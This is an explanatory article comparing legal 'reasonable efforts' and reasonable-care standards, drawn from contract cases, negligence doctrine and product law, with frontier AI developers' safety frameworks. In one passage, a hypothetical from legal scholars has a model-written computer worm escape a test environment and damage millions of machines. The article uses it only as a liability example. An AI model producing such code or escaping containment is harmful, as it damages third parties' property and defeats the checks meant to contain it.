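# "Reasonable efforts" standards in law and in frontier AI safety frameworks

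## What is a duty to make reasonable efforts?

A duty to make reasonable efforts is a legal obligation to act in a certain way, rather than to bring about a certain outcome. It goes by many names. A company that takes a licence to sell a drug may promise its "best efforts" to sell it, and a driver owes everyone else on the road "reasonable care", the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. Some product laws measure manufacturers against the "state of the art", roughly the most advanced knowledge or technique available at a given time. A judge, a jury or a regulator usually works out afterwards what these phrases required in a particular case, since the phrases themselves don't list specific actions.

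Since 2023, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have published policies on how they will keep severe risks from those models acceptably low. These policies use similar wording, such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently". Whether an outsider could ever show that a developer had broken such a promise depends on what these words require. Courts and regulators in older fields have spent far longer working that out than anyone in AI.

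### Effort and result

Suppose a driver asks a garage to fit new brake pads and fix an intermittent rattle. The garage can guarantee the new pads, and it has a duty of result for them. If the car leaves with the old pads, the garage has breached that duty, even if the mechanics tried to replace them. The garage has only a duty of effort for the rattle. A competent mechanic might spend a day looking for the cause and never find it, and the garage would still have met its duty.

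The UNIDROIT Principles, model contract rules for international trade drafted by an intergovernmental institute in Rome, include a similar example. In the official comment, available in Unilex's *Preamble (Purpose of the Principles)*, a firm that repairs a machine may have to use best efforts on the quality of the repair in general and achieve a specific result in replacing certain spare parts.

The two duties require very different evidence. The comment describes a distributor that promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000. The sales figures are enough to show that it has failed to perform its duty, and only an event beyond its control could excuse it. Another distributor promises only its best efforts to expand sales. To decide whether it has kept that promise, a judge has to ask what a reasonable firm of the same kind would have done about advertising, customer visits and service,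 given the product, the market, the competition and the firm's own size and experience. That requires evidence of what the firm did and some knowledge of how comparable firms behave. The judge will also expect more of a specialist than of a less sophisticated business.

Contracts do not always make clear which duty a party has taken on. The UNIDROIT Principles list four factors that help to decide: the wording, the price and other terms, the risk involved, and how far the other party can influence the outcome. A builder promises a result by undertaking that work "will be completed before 31 December", but not by undertaking "to try". An unusually high price suggests a guarantee. The comment illustrates risk with two examples. A seller of 20 tons of steel must deliver it on the agreed day. A space agency launching a satellite, in a field where 22% of past launches have failed, cannot be expected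 to guarantee an orbit, so it owes the diligence that such launches require "in view of the present state of technology".

A duty of effort is still a duty, though. The comment also covers an agreement under which a sale will go ahead if the seller decides to sell. That seller owes nothing, because the condition is entirely at the seller's discretion. Much of the difficulty with vague commitments is in telling a loosely worded duty of effort from a statement like this, which creates no duty.

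### Rules and standards

Lawmakers who want to control a risky activity can write the details down in advance or leave them for a court to decide. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) calls a law a "rule" if lawmakers fix its content before anyone acts, and a "standard" if a court supplies its content afterwards. For example, a law that lists the chemicals nobody may release into the water supply is a rule, while a law that bans releasing "hazardous substances" without listing them is a standard.

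The difference is one of degree, and it depends on more than the wording. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which chemicals are dangerous, the vague ban works almost exactly like the list.

Rules take more work to write than standards, because somebody has to study the regulated activity first, but less work to follow and apply. Kaplow therefore favours rules for things that many people do often, such as dry cleaners disposing of their fluids, and standards where behaviour varies so much that any particular situation is rare. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so it looks more like the second case.

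Fast-changing technology adds further reasons to wait. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that regulators may fail to keep requirements up to date when innovation moves quickly, and that they will probably know much less than the companies they regulate. A court that looks back at one incident can judge the precautions on their merits. Precise wording can also show people how to get round the law, for instance in tax.

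These arguments have limits. Kaplow does not accept that the prospect of change makes guidance worthless in the meantime, because agencies revise detailed rules and legislatures rewrite tax codes all the time. Courts can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment after a claim is filed, as van der Merwe and colleagues concede, and most viable claims settle first, which leaves no ruling for other companies to learn from. Until a court rules, companies have to guess what the law of negligence requires. That uncertainty may lead them to take too much care or, if it is great enough, too little.

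Ignorance is probably a stronger reason than speed for choosing a standard. If nobody yet knows which tests or safeguards are enough, a legislature that writes them into a rule is likely to choose the wrong ones. This reason weakens as knowledge accumulates. Kaplow describes precedent as partly converting a standard into a rule. Once a court has decided what counted as reasonable in one case, everyone in a similar position has clearer guidance.

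### Contract, negligence and product safety

Most of the experience with such standards comes from contract law, negligence law and product safety law. Contract law enforces promises. Negligence is part of tort, the law of civil wrongs. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call contract "the law of deals" and tort "the law of duties", because tort duties exist whether or not anyone agreed to them. Product safety law consists largely of statutes and regulations that set safety requirements for businesses' goods, along with rules on liability to people injured by a product.

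| | Contract | Negligence | Product safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | A party that made a promise | Anyone whose conduct puts others at risk | Manufacturers, importers and other businesses that the law covers |
| To whom? | The other party, and sometimes a third party that the contract is meant to benefit | Everyone foreseeably at risk | Users and the wider public |
| Who decides? | A court or an arbitrator | A judge or jury | Often a regulator first, with courts hearing appeals and injury claims |
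| What follows from breach? | Usually damages, sometimes an end to the contract | Damages for the injured person | Recalls, orders, fines or damages |

The entries are simplified, and the law differs between countries. For AI, the most important difference between the standards is whom a company answers to. A developer's contract with a business customer does little for a stranger whose computer the developer's model has damaged, but the developer also owes a duty of reasonable care to that stranger. This duty doesn't come from a contract, although a contract can limit it in some cases, and it applies even if the developer has published nothing about safety.

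A person who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. In a hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers at an AI company ask a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages property on millions of machines. The company owed a duty to the machines' owners if they were foreseeably at risk. Breach depends on whether it took reasonable precautions. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* quotes the main factors for judging this from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law: how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome the precautions would have been.

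Causation normally requires proof that the injury would not have happened without the breach. Damage means an injury of a kind for which courts award compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) notes that American courts are generally less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost revenue, than for personal injury or property damage.

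Carelessness alone is therefore not enough for a negligence claim. If the worm had stayed inside the test environment, the company would have owed no damages, even if it had been just as careless. A regulator with suitable powers, however, can act before any harm occurs.

Some liability does not depend on the quality of a company's efforts. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes, and the victim does not have to prove a lack of care. Storing explosives in a populated area is a typical example of an activity covered by this rule. van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably be classed as an abnormally dangerous activity and so be covered too, but courts are generally reluctant to add new activities to this category. Product liability, despite its reputation for strictness, combines strict and negligence-like tests, and the mix varies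 between American states.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a frontier AI developer's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Developers give these policies different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The evaluation group METR introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September 2023.

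Safety frameworks became a shared commitment at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks.

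The signatories undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they would keep risks below them. They also undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. These commitments mix duties of effort with duties of result. No company promised that catastrophe would never happen, and such a promise would be hard to keep. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from performing even well-known and overtly harmful actions. The undertaking not to deploy looks more like a duty of result, since a company can always decline to release a model. But it depends on how much risk remains after mitigation, which the company assesses itself.

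The wording is also flexible in some places and stricter elsewhere. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), uses "as appropriate" four times, once about whether to assess risks before and during training. Yet its last sentence reads: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

Frameworks differ a good deal but usually have similar parts. A framework starts with the risks it covers, most often chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. It typically sets capability thresholds for these risks, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and use CBRN weapons. If tests find that ability, the developer adds security measures,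 deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Some safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and others restrict what users can get the model to do. Governance provisions cover who makes decisions, who checks them and how the company revises the framework.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) draws on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to describe how these parts ought to connect. The developer first states its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then works out how a model could cause harm and uses this to set pairs of measurable thresholds. Each pair links a level of model ability to the level of safeguards needed to keep the remaining risk within the tolerance. If the safeguards fall short, the developer stops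 development or deployment until they improve. Actual frameworks are looser and, according to Bengio and colleagues, typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider has little to measure the safeguards against.

They also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Four of them are dated between February and May 2026. Anyone checking whether a company kept its commitments must first establish which version applied at the time.

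The meaning of "reasonable" matters here because frameworks rely on similar words, such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficient", and nobody can tell whether a developer has complied without first deciding what those words require. Courts may have to decide this when someone sues over harm, as may regulators when they enforce laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

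## What do courts require of a party that promised its best efforts?

A party that promises its best efforts usually has to take all reasonable steps towards the agreed goal, even if some cost it money, but it does not have to ruin itself. If those steps fail, it has still kept its promise. Most recent cases come from Delaware, because many large American mergers use its law. The state's Court of Chancery hears business disputes without a jury, and its judges write opinions that go through a company's conduct almost month by month.

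### The supposed ladder of efforts

Deal lawyers have traditionally ranked efforts clauses, which require a party to work toward a result without guaranteeing it. Guidance from an American Bar Association committee puts "best efforts" at the top, requiring a party to do essentially everything in its power. "Reasonable best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" come next, followed by "commercially reasonable efforts", which doesn't require steps that would hurt the party's business. "Good faith efforts" is at the bottom and requires little more than honesty and fair dealing.

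Delaware courts have mostly declined to enforce these distinctions. In Williams v. Energy Transfer (2017), a pipeline company had agreed to buy its rival Williams, on condition that its own tax lawyers gave a favourable opinion on the deal. It promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to get the opinion and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the merger. The lawyers decided they could not give the opinion, and the merger collapsed. The Delaware Supreme Court read both promises as a duty to take all reasonable steps, so the buyer could not simply wait for its lawyers. Williams still lost, because the evidence did not suggest that the buyer's passivity had affected the lawyers' conclusion.

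The Court of Chancery took the same approach the following year in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al* (Laster, 2018). The German group Fresenius had agreed to buy Akorn, an American generic drug maker. Akorn had promised to use commercially reasonable efforts to run its business in the ordinary course until the sale closed. An anonymous whistleblower then wrote to Fresenius about Akorn's product development and quality controls. Fresenius investigated and found pervasive problems with the reliability of Akorn's data. Akorn played these down in a misleading presentation to its main regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

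The court judged whether Akorn had made the promised effort by comparing it with a generic drug maker operating normally. Such a company audits its plants regularly and fixes the problems it finds. It keeps data that a regulator can trust, does not send the FDA fabricated results, and investigates serious allegations properly. Akorn fell short on all of these after signing. Laster held that the breach was material and gave Fresenius one of several grounds for ending the deal. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision on other grounds and did not rule on this one.

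Fresenius had also promised, without any efforts wording, to take all actions necessary for antitrust approval. It broke that promise by adopting the wrong strategy for about a week, although the breach was too minor to affect the outcome. Under an efforts clause, a misjudgement that the company corrected so quickly might not have counted as a breach.

In Menn v. ConMed (2022), the Court of Chancery applied the "all reasonable steps" reading to another variant, "commercially best efforts". ConMed had bought the developer of a surgical device and later dropped the device over safety concerns, and the court found no breach.

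English judges have kept slightly more of the distinction between efforts standards. In Rhodia v. Huntsman (2007), the High Court suggested that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take only one reasonable course, while "best endeavours" probably requires it to take all of them. Even in England, a party can learn little from the adjective about what to do on a given day, because it needs to know how much of its own money and convenience it must give up.

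### How far a party must sacrifice its own interests

The leading American case concerns Falstaff Brewing, which bought the Ballantine beer brand in 1972 for $4 million plus a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel sold over six years. Falstaff promised its best efforts to "promote and maintain a high volume of sales", but it lost money on the brand. A new owner took control of Falstaff in 1975, cut Ballantine's advertising from about $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed most of its distribution centres. Sales and royalties then collapsed.

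In Bloor v. Falstaff (1979), a federal appeals court in New York held that Falstaff had broken its best-efforts promise. Falstaff did not have to spend itself into bankruptcy, and it could give reasonable consideration to its own interests. But because it had promised to pursue sales volume, it could not pursue profit without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales.

The court also made such cases easier to prove. The seller's trustee showed that Falstaff had been content to let sales plummet, and did not have to list the steps a diligent brewer would have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster, and it failed. The trial court had used the sales of two comparable beers to estimate the lost royalties.

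England's Court of Appeal went at least as far in Jet2 v. Blackpool Airport (2012). The airport had signed a 15-year agreement to use its best endeavours to promote the airline Jet2's low-cost services. For years it handled Jet2's flights early in the morning and late at night, at a loss. In 2010 it gave a week's notice that it would stop. Two of the three judges held that this was a breach. They reasoned that a low-cost airline needs to fly outside normal hours, so a promise to promote its business could require the airport to stay open at a loss. They accepted that the duty might have a limit, for example if it became clear that Jet2 could never run profitable low-cost flights from Blackpool.

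The UK Supreme Court set a different limit in RTI v. MUR Shipping (2024), holding unanimously that reasonable endeavours do not require a party to accept a substitute for what the contract specifies, even if the substitute would do that party no harm. RTI had to pay a shipowner, MUR, in US dollars, and American sanctions then threatened to delay the payments. The contract let MUR suspend its services in that situation unless reasonable endeavours could overcome the problem. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the cost of conversion. The court held that MUR was entitled to refuse because reasonable endeavours are endeavours to perform the contract as written.

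These rulings are consistent with one another, but they leave a wide range of cases unsettled. A party may have to lose some money but not a ruinous amount, and nobody can say in advance where the limit is. Companies that want more certainty define the required effort in the contract.

### Effort measured against other companies

Such definitions are common when owners sell a company partly for an "earn-out", a later payment that depends on how well its product does. After the sale, the buyer controls the product and may prefer to spend its money elsewhere. The sellers therefore ask for a promise of commercially reasonable efforts and a definition of that phrase.

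One kind of description uses an outward-facing standard, which compares the buyer's conduct with what comparable companies would do. Some AI safety frameworks also refer to competitors' conduct, so courts' difficulties with this standard are relevant to those frameworks as well as to drug development.

The drug company Cephalon accepted such a clause when it bought Ception Therapeutics in 2010, with earn-outs of up to $400 million, according to Cadwalader's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies "Commercially Reasonable Efforts" in Earn-Out Provisions*. The clause's benchmark was a company with largely the same resources and expertise as Cephalon. Cephalon and its successor Teva later stopped developing Ception's drug for a disease of the oesophagus. In trials, the drug had reduced the number of cells involved in the disease but had not relieved symptoms better than a placebo.

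Ception's former shareholders sued in *Himawan v. Cephalon* and lost in April 2024. The judge had to ask whether a reasonable actor facing the same circumstances would have continued, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2024), and he concluded that it would not. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in a short order (Traynor, 2025).

The judge also refused to apply the merger cases directly. A clause about closing a merger requires a party to pursue the result unless that would be unreasonable. In Himawan, the buyer had complete discretion over development, limited only by the efforts clause. Two contracts can therefore both require "commercially reasonable efforts" but start from opposite presumptions about whether a party must pursue the result.

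Four months later, another Delaware judge applied a similar clause and found a breach. Alexion had bought a small company, Syntimmune, in 2018 to develop an antibody for rare autoimmune diseases. It paid $400 million upfront and promised up to $800 million more as the drug passed eight milestones. For seven years it had to make the efforts that similar companies typically would, unless they were contrary to prudent business judgment.

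In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Zurn (2024) first had to decide what to compare Alexion with. At least four rivals were developing drugs of the same type, but they had all worked under different conditions from Alexion and from each other. As in *Himawan*, a direct comparison with real companies was unworkable, so the judge considered what a typical company of Alexion's size would have done with a similar drug at a similar stage. The evidence for this included the rivals' conduct, expert testimony and Alexion's own earlier plans.

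The results differed from one decision to the next:

- In April 2020, Alexion cut most of the drug's funding because the drug could not contribute to "10 by 2023", a public goal of launching ten products by 2023. This fell short of the required effort. The goal was peculiar to Alexion, and all the rivals had made some clinical progress that year. But the sellers could not show that the cut had cost them a milestone, so they recovered nothing for it.
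- Alexion also stopped developing an intravenous version for one disease in order to concentrate on an injection under the skin. The two versions were by then likely to reach the market at closer to the same time, and a similar company would have taken that into account. Zurn found no breach.
- In December 2021, Alexion ended the whole programme and blamed new trial data. The data showed the drug building up in volunteers' bodies for unknown reasons, which was at most a hypothetical safety risk. A company making the required effort would have gathered more data, so this was a breach.

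The judge concluded that the real reason was the merger savings Alexion had to deliver. AstraZeneca, a much larger company, had bought Alexion in July 2021 and promised that the merger would save $500 million a year.

In a second opinion, Zurn (2025) set damages for this breach at about $181 million. Nobody could know whether the drug would have succeeded, so the judge multiplied each milestone payment by the probability of reaching that milestone and discounted the result to its value at the time of the breach. Alexion separately owed $130 million for a milestone the drug had already reached. The case was still open in August 2026, when Zurn (2026) wrote a letter addressing the interest and about $12 million that the sellers' side owed Alexion over defective drug supplies.

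In August 2020, AstraZeneca agreed to make "best reasonable efforts" to supply the European Union with 300 million doses of its Covid-19 vaccine. The contract set an outward-facing standard, defining these as the efforts a company of similar size and resources would make, taking into account the urgent need for a vaccine. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021, far fewer than planned, and the European Commission sued in Brussels.

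On 18 June 2021, the Brussels court found that AstraZeneca had seriously breached its contract by not using British factories to supply the EU, since the contract listed them among the production sites. The court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses in three instalments by 27 September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had wanted 120 million by the end of June, so both sides claimed victory. They settled in September.

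This was an interim ruling under Belgian law, so it has limited weight as a precedent, but it shows that a court can enforce a duty of effort while there is still time to perform it. The Delaware judges could only award damages for programmes that the buyers had already abandoned.

### Effort measured against the company's own projects

An inward-facing standard compares how a company treats one project with how it treats its own similar projects. The most expensive example so far comes from Johnson & Johnson's (J&J) 2019 purchase of Auris, a surgical robotics company. J&J paid $3.4 billion and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's robots reached ten regulatory and sales milestones. Auris worried that J&J would favour Verb, a robot J&J was already developing with a partner, so it negotiated a clause requiring efforts "consistent with the usual practice" of J&J for "priority medical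 device products" of similar potential at a similar stage.

In practice, Velys, J&J's robot for orthopaedic surgery, was the only priority device similar enough to use for the comparison. Its team had worked to aggressive timelines, with cash rewards for quick FDA clearance, and had started with a simple version of the device.

J&J treated Auris's main robot, iPlatform, very differently. Within days of closing the deal, it set up a contest called Project Manhattan between iPlatform and Verb. More than 80 Auris staff left their planned work to prepare an early prototype for complex operations that the first milestone did not require. After iPlatform won, J&J merged the two projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the team. It also dropped the plan to seek clearance for simple procedures first. By the end of 2021, it had shelved iPlatform without submitting it to the FDA.

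The Court of Chancery ruled against J&J in September 2024 and awarded just over $1 billion. J&J did not contest most of the facts on appeal. It argued that each of its decisions was a business judgment under one of the ten factors the contract allowed it to consider, which included safety, competition and expected profit.

The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this reading in January 2026 in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow 2026). It reasoned that the factors could not cancel J&J's promise to treat the robots as priority devices. The factors let J&J choose between reasonable routes to the milestones, but did not let it pursue other business goals through steps that would predictably prevent the milestones from being met.

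The same clause protected J&J over Monarch, Auris's other robot. One milestone depended on a J&J catheter that the FDA had not yet approved for use in the lungs. A patient died during a study of the catheter, and J&J spent time arguing to the FDA that new trials were unnecessary. The FDA insisted on them, and J&J missed the deadline. With hindsight the strategy was flawed, but J&J did not breach the clause, because it had been trying to reach the milestone by a route that was reasonable at the time.

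J&J also won back part of the money. The contract tied the regulatory milestones to one type of FDA clearance, 510(k). After the sale, the FDA decided that new surgical robots like iPlatform needed a different review for their first clearance. The trial judge had used the "implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing", an unwritten term in every Delaware contract, to extend J&J's duty for the first milestone to the new review. LeGrow reversed this because both companies could have foreseen the change and written it into the contract.

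The trial judge based damages on the parties' own forecasts from before the merger, which put the chance of reaching the first iPlatform milestone at 75% on average and the chance for each of the other five at 80%. The judge awarded 75% of the $400 million tied to the first milestone and 80% of the $750 million tied to the others, for a total of $900 million. The reversal removed the $300 million for the first milestone. J&J also owed about $61 million for fraud because its chief executive had described the catheter milestone as almost certain without mentioning the patient's death. With interest, the final judgment came to about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm.

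The implied covenant can also limit a party's discretion, which may matter more for vaguely worded promises. Where a contract gives one party discretion over something central to the deal, a Delaware court may require that party to use it reasonably and in good faith. LeGrow cited an older case in which an underwriter could cancel a sale in its "absolute judgment" but still had to act honestly and fairly.

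Which yardstick works better depends on what comparisons are available. The inward-facing clause in the J&J case let the judge compare J&J's efforts with a real project that had a known budget, schedule and bonus plan, whereas the Alexion judge had to construct a hypothetical company. But that comparison was useful because J&J had run the other project well. A buyer that neglected all its products could have met the same clause while neglecting the acquired one too. An outward-facing yardstick avoids that problem, but it relies on information that competitors have little reason to share, and it requires little if the whole industry does too little. More careful drafting can reduce these weaknesses, but either comparison still needs evidence.

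### The evidence that decided these cases

A plaintiff in these cases normally has to prove on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, that the company's effort was lacking. Very few companies write down that they intend to break a promise, so judges infer a lack of effort from what the company spent, whom it assigned, what it rewarded and what its managers told one another.

Budgets were useful evidence because the judge could trace their practical effects. After Alexion cut its budget in 2020, an internal message told staff "pencils down" on preparing trial protocols. When new supplies of the drug arrived that September, Alexion was not ready to use them. J&J's accounts were also useful evidence. In April 2020 it wrote down the value of all the milestone payments to zero, which produced a gain of about $984 million. It told Auris's leaders that the reason was the FDA's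 change of policy, but its own regulatory team had expected that change to make no significant difference to the timetable.

J&J's staffing and pay suggest that it did not want its employees to prioritize iPlatform's regulatory milestones. Within a year of the merger with Verb, every engineer in iPlatform's original clinical engineering team had left. J&J then replaced the bonuses for reaching the contract's regulatory milestones with a single bonus for a later and vaguer goal, and executives told employees that the original milestones had been "canceled". J&J's Velys project had no such departures or changes to its bonuses and milestones.

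The most damaging document was probably an exchange between J&J's chief executive and its chief financial officer. The chief executive asked why a combined robot was worth less than the two separate ones. The chief financial officer replied that the figures looked better "when you consider what will also happen with [the] contingent payment", meaning that J&J would save money if it missed the milestones. The contract expressly prohibited J&J from considering the cost of those payments.

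Alexion's own plans counted against it. Under a decision tree it had drawn up in October 2021, development of the drug would continue if the immune reactions seen in the trial did not affect safety or efficacy. By mid-November Alexion believed that this condition was met, and an outside consultant it had hired saw no reason to stop. The development team wanted to carry on. Alexion ended the programme a month later anyway.

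Alexion's internal documents did not always help the sellers, who argued that the company had secretly decided in September to end the programme and then built a paper trail to justify it. One email from that month described stopping as "the current view", and another warned colleagues not to say that prioritisation was the reason for halting work on one disease. Zurn thought the second email might suggest a pretext but did not prove one. Zurn also gave little weight to a slide that listed programmes as "de-prioritized", because nobody at trial had explained who wrote it or what the word meant.

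Shortly before ending the programme, Alexion cut its estimate of the drug's chance of approval for one disease from 30% to 10%. The judge gave this change little weight too, calling the method behind such estimates a subjective black box. A company is judged on what it knew and did at the time, so the judge gave no weight to a February 2022 presentation that supported Alexion's theory about the trial data. Alexion did not have that information when it made the decision.

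Almost all of this evidence came from inside the companies, and the sellers obtained it by suing. In the J&J case, the parties exchanged more than 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses under oath for 78 days before a ten-day trial. The shareholders filed their claim in October 2020 and obtained a final judgment in January 2026.

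## How do courts decide whether someone took reasonable care?

Courts decide whether someone took reasonable care mainly by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. They also look at what others in the same trade do, any applicable safety law, and sometimes a company's own rulebook. Of these, only a breach of a specific safety law comes close to settling the matter. In the United States, a jury decides unless the answer is too clear for reasonable people to disagree.

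### The Carroll Towing formula

The best-known version of the comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, had to divide the blame for a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men working from a tug adjusted the mooring lines badly, and all six barges drifted downriver until a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon.

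The tug companies were at fault for letting the barges drift. They argued that the barge's owner should bear part of the loss, because the bargee should have been on board. Judge Learned Hand went through a century of decisions about absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there couldn't be one, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary: the probability P that the barge will break away, the injury L that will result if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

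B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but he also said that a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". In wartime New York, tugs were constantly moving barges in and out during the short January days, and it was foreseeable that someone would do the work carelessly. Hand held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse, and this bargee had made up a story to explain his absence. The owner therefore recovered only two-thirds of its losses from the sinking, though it recovered all of its losses from the collision.

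### A worked example

Lawyers and economists usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time. Omitting the precaution is negligent if it costs less than the expected loss it would avert, which is the loss multiplied by how much the precaution would reduce its probability.

Suppose an accident at a plant would cause $10 billion of damage. A safety system that costs $5 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The second column below repeats the calculation with both chances a hundred times smaller.

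| | Higher estimate | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an accident without the system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Yearly chance with the system | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Expected yearly loss without the system | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with the system | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Expected loss averted | $8 million | $80,000 |
| Cost of the system | $5 million | $5 million |
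| Is it negligent to do without it? | Yes | No |

The cost and possible damage are the same in both columns, so the verdict depends only on the probability estimate. If the system always removes four-fifths of the risk, the company needs it only when the yearly chance of an accident would otherwise be above 1 in 1,600.

Ten years without an accident at a plant would not show which estimate was right, because that outcome is almost equally likely under either one. Its probability is 99% if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and 99.99% if the yearly risk is 1 in 100,000. Each side in a lawsuit could therefore find an expert to defend the estimate it preferred. The formula works much better for common accidents, such as falls in supermarkets, because records show how often they happen.

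A precaution can also be legally required but cost the company more than it saves. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can't pay more in damages than it has. If the company in the example were worth $1 billion, the safety system would save it at most about $800,000 a year in expected damages, even on the higher estimate. The other $7.2 million of benefit would go to people the company could not have compensated.

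### The Restatement and the critics

The Restatement (Third) of Torts keeps Hand's three considerations but drops the inequality. Section 3 calls them the "primary factors" in deciding whether someone used "reasonable care under all the circumstances", which leaves room for other factors. The section also counts only foreseeable harm, so a court should judge a company on the risks the company could have recognised beforehand.

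Justice Don Willett quoted this section in his concurrence in *UDR Texas Properties, L.P. v. Alan Petrie* (2017), a Texas Supreme Court case about a property owner's liability for a third party's crime. He treated the section and Hand's formula as two versions of the same mainstream view. He worried that after Texas judges weigh risk against burden to decide whether a property owner owed any duty, the jury may have to weigh the same things again to decide whether the owner was negligent.

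Willett also cited the film *Fight Club*, in which a car company multiplies the number of cars by the failure rate and the average out-of-court settlement, and recalls the cars only if the total exceeds the cost of a recall. He called this a memorable restatement of Hand's formula, but the film's company counts only what it will have to pay, whereas Hand's L covers the whole injury.

Critics doubt that the formula describes what courts do. One difficulty is measurement. Hand himself wrote in Moisan v. Loftus (1949) that statistics on the probability of an accident are never available and that the likely injury cannot be estimated even roughly. Juries rarely attempt the calculation. They usually hear only a general definition based on the reasonable person, like the one Willett quoted from an earlier Texas case.

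Other critics object to the purpose that the formula implies. Tilley's *Tort Law Inside Out* argues from a linguistic study of the Restatement that tort law is primarily about community, and that economists have read their own goal of efficiency into it. The formula also counts a dollar of precaution the same as a dollar of injury, which may be unfair because the company bears the burden of the precaution while a stranger who never agreed to the risk bears the injury. British safety law gives the risk more weight. Its "reasonably practicable" test requires a company to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

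These criticisms weaken the formula more as a calculation than as a guide to evidence. Whatever a jury thinks tort law is for, it will want to know how likely the harm was, how bad it could have been and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

### Industry custom

Courts can use industry custom, meaning what companies in a trade usually do, as evidence that does not depend on anyone's probability estimate. If most companies in a trade have adopted a precaution, it is evidently affordable, and many experienced people must think it worthwhile. In Trimarco v. Klein (1982), for example, New York's highest court allowed a jury to consider the widespread use of shatterproof glass in shower doors when judging whether a defendant had taken reasonable care.

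The harder question is whether a company can defend itself by showing that its competitors were no more careful. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also written by Hand. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. A government station had broadcast forecasts of rising winds on the morning and evening of the day before. Four other tows took shelter after the morning forecast, but the two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios were not working, and so carried on. The radios were the captains' own, and Hand described them as "partly a toy".

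Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand did not accept this as an excuse for not having them. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts ultimately decide which precautions are required, and some are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

About 250 later opinions cite the case, usually for the principle that an entire industry can be careless. The decision did not require a principle that broad. Hand found that there was "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and others did not, so he only had to say that the more careful operators were right. Strictly, he also held that the tugs were unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage, not that their owner was negligent. The facts also favoured liability unusually strongly. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and the master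 of the *Montrose* admitted that he would have sought shelter if he had received a report like the evening forecast.

The broader principle is now standard American law. Under Section 13 of the Restatement, quoted by Open Casebook, complying with custom is evidence that someone was not negligent but "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence but does not prove it. Under New Mexico's model jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, compliance with industry standards is evidence of ordinary care "but it is not conclusive".

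A defendant is still entitled to present evidence of custom. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court considered the case of a high school baseball player hit by a foul ball in an unprotected part of a dugout. Justice Wiggins wrote that there was enough evidence to support the jury's verdict against the school, but that the trial judge had been wrong to stop the school from presenting evidence of custom.

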